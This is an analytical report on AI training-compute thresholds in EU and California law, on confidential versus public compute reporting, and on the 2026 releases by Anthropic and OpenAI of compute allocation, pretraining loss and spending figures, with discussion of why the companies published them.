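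The EU already uses a threshold of 10^25. The European Commission said in its answers to common questions that this was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, but Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to a change.

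Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would be a mistake if Anthropic's statement is typical of the leading companies. It would remove the automatic presumption from many of the models the law was written for, and the Commission would have to designate them one at a time.

Both complaints arise because technology changes while a threshold stays fixed. More companies pass it as compute gets cheaper, and better methods let capable models stay below it. No single number fixes both problems, but a revenue test like SB 53's spares small companies, and the EU's power to designate models by capability can catch efficient ones. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and keeps it mainly because developers can estimate it easily. Unlike tests of capability, a compute threshold can also be applied before training starts, because a developer already knows roughly how much compute it will use.

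### Whether confidential reports can replace publication

Watchdogs had some influence on these laws, though it is hard to measure. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a forum post published during the Commission's public consultation in spring 2025, urged people concerned about AI safety to comment on the thresholds and on how to estimate compute. The final guidelines count compute beyond the main training run, but the post doesn't show who persuaded the Commission. In California, the advocacy group Encode co-sponsored SB 53 and won a requirement that developers publish safety frameworks, as well as protection for whistleblowers.

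Advocates of disclosure obtained much less on compute. The AI Act gives the figures to regulators, which is roughly the arrangement Americans for Responsible Innovation wants for its proposed confidential reports on automated research. No jurisdiction discussed here legally requires the public compute total for each model that Our World in Data requested. The closest American proposal is the bill that would let the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure requirements for the largest models, but these would cover compute only if the agency chose to include it.

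The best argument for confidential reporting is that it gives the number to a regulator who can act on it without giving it to competitors. A regulator can also demand information that a company would never publish, such as the method behind an estimate or the compute planned for a future model. And a company risks a fine if it sends the Commission a false figure, but may face no penalty for posting one on its website.

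But a confidential figure doesn't help the people who most often ask for it. Epoch AI can't use figures held by the AI Office to correct its estimates, and researchers can't use them to separate the effect of compute from that of know-how. The Commission could do that analysis itself, since it has a legal right to data that is accurate enough. However, it collects compute figures to decide which rules apply, and its small evaluation unit has other priorities.

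Secrecy also removes an easy check on the figures companies report to the regulator. If the totals were public, rivals and academics could compare them with a company's known chips, its spending and its models' performance, and might notice a figure that was far too low. When reports are confidential, only the regulator can make these comparisons, and the three nonprofits behind the open letter doubt that the EU is equipped to do so.

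Confidential reporting is also fragile. When President Trump revoked the 2023 order, the federal government lost its main legal basis for collecting the reports, and the public had no figures of its own to use instead. Published figures remain available even after the legal requirement to report them ends.

A regulator could reduce these problems without publishing every total. It could release combined figures for all developers, or individual totals after a year. It could also state what it is withholding. METR did this in its study of Anthropic by including a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

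## What developers have released in 2026

Developers have not published a compute total for any leading model on Hannah Ritchie's December 2026 timeline. But between September and December, Anthropic and OpenAI published several related figures.

| Date | Company | What it published | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Anthropic | Safety's share of research compute in one week | Percent |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Spending on compute, in its share-sale filing | Dollars |
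| 22 November | OpenAI | Pretraining loss of 13 models | Loss |
| 4 December | Anthropic | Pretraining loss of its Claude models | Loss |
| 4 December | Anthropic | An upper limit on training compute for most 2026 models | FLOP |

### How Anthropic divides its research compute

The September figures appear in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research Claude does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute figures are for one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, reports that safety research took 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development. The share was 12 percent within AI-led research, where Claude does most of a task and people supervise.

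An outsider can also work out from these two percentages that AI-led work can't have used much more than half of all research compute. If it had used half, the 12 percent of it that went to safety would equal 6 percent of the total, which is all the safety compute there was.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's research work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. To get that figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks and had a separate Claude model grade how automated each kind of task was. Because the figure measures tasks, it doesn't show how much compute the AI-led ones used.

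Anthropic's 6 percent is close to what Dean and Larsen assumed for a hypothetical company that isn't slowing down. In their illustration, research other than capabilities work takes 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research and development, or about 6 percent. When the company slows down, that research takes 11 of 30 points, or 37 percent. Anthropic's figure could therefore serve as a baseline. If Anthropic later announced a slowdown but still reported 6 percent, readers would have reason to doubt the slowdown. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing.

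Readers can't work out from the percentages how many chips Anthropic has or how many operations went into any model. The percentages also cover only research, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing that week, including serving customers, could be much smaller. The week may also be unusual, because a large training run would lower safety's share while it lasted. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training, so the share is a poor measure of its total effort on safety.

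According to Park's summary, for outsiders to verify the compute figures, Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions with the results, and someone would have to rerun its classifier on a random sample of jobs. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations roughly the same access as its own risk assessors and let them monitor such measurements. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". If the evaluators do this work, Anthropic's allocation figures will have been both published and audited, unlike any FLOP total in the transparency index.

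### OpenAI's loss data

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. To measure loss, researchers give a model text that it has not trained on and record the probability it assigned to each correct next token. They then take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results:

loss = average of −ln(p)

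Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the loss. A perfect model would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the term in OpenAI's article, is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.15, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

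OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's and OpenAI's data, gives a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model from November that OpenAI had not released.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, joined where the trend changed. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the calculation. The gap between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra represents about ten weeks of progress at the new rate, compared with almost 16 months at the old rate.

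OpenAI's underlying progress may not have become seven times faster. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on, and that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, suspects the graph's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but considers it possible.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, each is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. The change came too early to explain a break in February 2026. But if OpenAI didn't correct for it, the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later acceleration look larger.

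gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The break in the trend coincides with a model called Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described in similar terms. If this is correct, the rapid fall in loss is partly catching up, and OpenAI could not keep it going for long. gw doesn't claim to know that it is correct, but argues that METR should have included it as the explanation to beat.

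The acceleration is also much weaker in measures of what the models can do. According to 机器之心, METR estimated that loss was falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster than before, but found no comparable change in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a possible reason METR suggested on 5 December, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as the long reasoning they write before answering. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that had received less review than its usual reports.

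None of the loss figures can be converted into training compute, because a model's loss also depends on its design and the quality of its training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the effects of data and design by combining public datasets and model designs from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26, so the factors could be quite different at the frontier. Even so, a company could greatly lower its loss without using more compute.

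Cotra and colleagues discuss what more data would help interpret the trend. Each model's training compute would be especially useful for the dispute with gw. If OpenAI was mostly catching up on scale, its compute should have jumped at about the same time as the break. If its methods were suddenly improving much faster, loss should have fallen quickly even between models trained with similar compute. Tests on more text, including text other than OpenAI's code, would also show whether the break is real, since a newer model could do better on that code because OpenAI trained it on more programming.

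### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. The table shows some of the values that 机器之心 took from the charts. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Claude model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
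| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's lowest loss is less than a third of OpenAI's, but this does not mean Claude predicts text better. OpenAI tested its models on private code, which Anthropic doesn't have, so the two companies must have used different text. Routine code, for example, is easier to predict than fiction because it has fewer plausible continuations. Differences between their tokenizers can also change the loss per token.

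Pachocki listed comparison between companies as one difficulty with using loss to set limits. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve this fairly easily by building a shared test set. Until someone builds one, outsiders can compare each company's models only with its own earlier ones.

Claude's loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, it fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview to 0.225 for the unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times as fast. This calculation is rougher than METR's because it uses only the first and last model in each period, but it suggests that Anthropic's progress in pretraining sped up much less than OpenAI's. That fits gw's view that OpenAI had been unusually far behind.

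The curve also gives hints about which models share a pretraining run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its successor 3.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Anthropic may have built all three on the same pretrained model, or on very similar ones, and made most of the improvement through later training. Outsiders still can't tell how much compute that training took.

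If companies did agree to limit loss, the published figures would become less trustworthy. According to 机器之心, Kaplan points out that customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company could make its figure look worse with almost no downside. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, since it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch a trick this obvious, but worry about subtler ones, such as a change of tokenizer.

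### The statement about 10^26 FLOP

On the same day, Anthropic made its only statement of the year about training compute in FLOP. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. McCandlish added that many took far less.

This shows outsiders which way their estimates have tended to err. Overestimating a new model's compute makes know-how look less important than it is, as the earlier example of a sixfold improvement showed. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer that put no limits on its own research could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Our World in Data wanted the compute figures to test claims like these, but Anthropic has given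 its conclusion without them.

The statement leaves out too much to take their place:

- **Which models.** If Anthropic had released nine models, "most" could mean five. The four largest could all have exceeded the limit, as long as some of the other five had advanced the frontier when they came out.
- **How far below.** A model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and one that took 10^25 both fit. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, that difference is worth 0.37 points of capability, or about eight months of progress at the frontier.
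- **What Anthropic counted.** The figure includes reinforcement learning, but it matters whether it also includes writing synthetic data or training a larger model that taught a smaller one.

The limit also reveals very little about the models' size, because almost any plausible combination of parameters and tokens would fit under it. By the 6ND rule, a model with 100 billion active parameters would stay below 10^26 FLOP if it trained on fewer than 167 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

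Anthropic could have met Our World in Data's request with a short table of models and totals. For the final training run, even a total for its flagship model rounded to one significant figure, with a sentence on method, would have met the transparency index's requirement, but an upper limit on unnamed models would not.

### What the spending figures add

Anthropic's share-sale filing in October gave outsiders a much better idea of its total compute. Josh You of Epoch AI put its third-quarter spending on computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about five billion hours on H100 chips, enough to run 2.3 million chips continuously for the quarter. Strauss and O'Reilly counted $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in that period. If that half of the spending went to compute at $4 per chip-hour instead, the total would fall to about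 1.7 million chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), written before the filing, shows how uncertain such conversions are. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42 percent as much as OpenAI. Yet OpenAI told investors that Anthropic's data centers had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or may pay less for computing because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's own chips. It also warns that OpenAI could be biased about a rival.

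Epoch AI combined these clues to estimate that Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. A training run under the limit in Anthropic's December statement would therefore use only a small part of the company's computing capacity. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments, synthetic data and other training, and the filing's spending total can't be used to determine how much of it helped produce any one model.

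Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though single training runs have become a poor guide to capability. This strengthens the AI Futures Project's case for tracking a company's total compute. Each model's training compute is still useful for measuring how efficient training has become, but that figure alone could lead readers to badly underestimate the compute the company used to achieve that efficiency.

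### Google, Meta, xAI and open-weight developers

In early December, Google was still under pressure to follow OpenAI and Anthropic. On 30 November, Mowshowitz had called on it to publish its loss data, and 机器之心 found others making the same request after Anthropic's release. Google, Meta and xAI had also published no compute totals for the leading models on Ritchie's timeline.

Outsiders also have trouble estimating how much compute these companies have. Google and Meta run their AI laboratories inside much larger businesses, so Epoch AI has to separate the compute used for frontier research from the compute used for things like recommending advertisements, which it doesn't have to do for Anthropic or OpenAI. It isn't sure how much of Google DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary products.

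Developers that released their models' weights in 2026 thereby revealed the parameter counts, but not the training compute. An open-weight release is therefore much more likely to satisfy a request for model size than a request for compute.

### What prompted the releases

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they published because of the debate about slowing AI development. Anthropic released its September measurements days after Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Wheatley quotes the company as wanting to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Pachocki hoped that OpenAI's data would be a step toward a shared scientific basis for pacing AI development, and Kaplan's article is about how to measure capabilities for the same purpose.

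The choice of figures fits that explanation, since loss and compute allocation could both be used to measure or enforce a slowdown, while a particular model's parameter count would be of little use. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thought loss was a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. If the companies had mainly wanted to satisfy the transparency index or Epoch AI, they would more likely have published FLOP totals.

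Rivalry affected the timing, since Kaplan presented Anthropic's loss curve as a reply to OpenAI's. The companies may also have welcomed a chance to show off, though neither gave this as a reason. Both curves include an unreleased model with a lower loss than any model the company was selling, and on Anthropic's chart its unreleased model scores almost seven points higher for capability than Fable 5.2, its best released model.

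The evidence that watchdogs prompted disclosure is weaker. Our World in Data published its request on 7 December, after all these releases, and the AI Futures Project proposed compute-allocation disclosures nearly two months after Anthropic's September figures. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its loss data four days before the company did, but Kaplan credits Pachocki's article. The transparency index's influence in 2024, by contrast, was easy to trace because companies disclosed new facts in reports they wrote for it.

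Watchdogs may still have helped indirectly. METR's staff had urged companies to share more, and Anthropic had faced criticism for redacting most of the evidence METR found most informative. Yet on the day it published its loss curve, Anthropic also refused to give a British parliamentary committee the full METR report. Outside pressure evidently had limits, and the company chose what to release. Pressure also came from inside the industry. Park reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

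Of these releases, only the spending figures in the share-sale filing clearly resulted from a legal requirement. Sam Altman linked OpenAI's loss data to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement by developers to establish safety standards. Anthropic's statement about 10^26 FLOP helped its case for changing the law. According to 机器之心, the company had argued since June for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish said the low totals had important implications for regulation.

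Investors could also have influenced the December release. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and evidence that it could train leading models cheaply and already had a stronger one might have attracted buyers. The timing is consistent with that motive, but Anthropic's stated reasons explain the release just as well, and no public evidence shows how much each mattered to the company.
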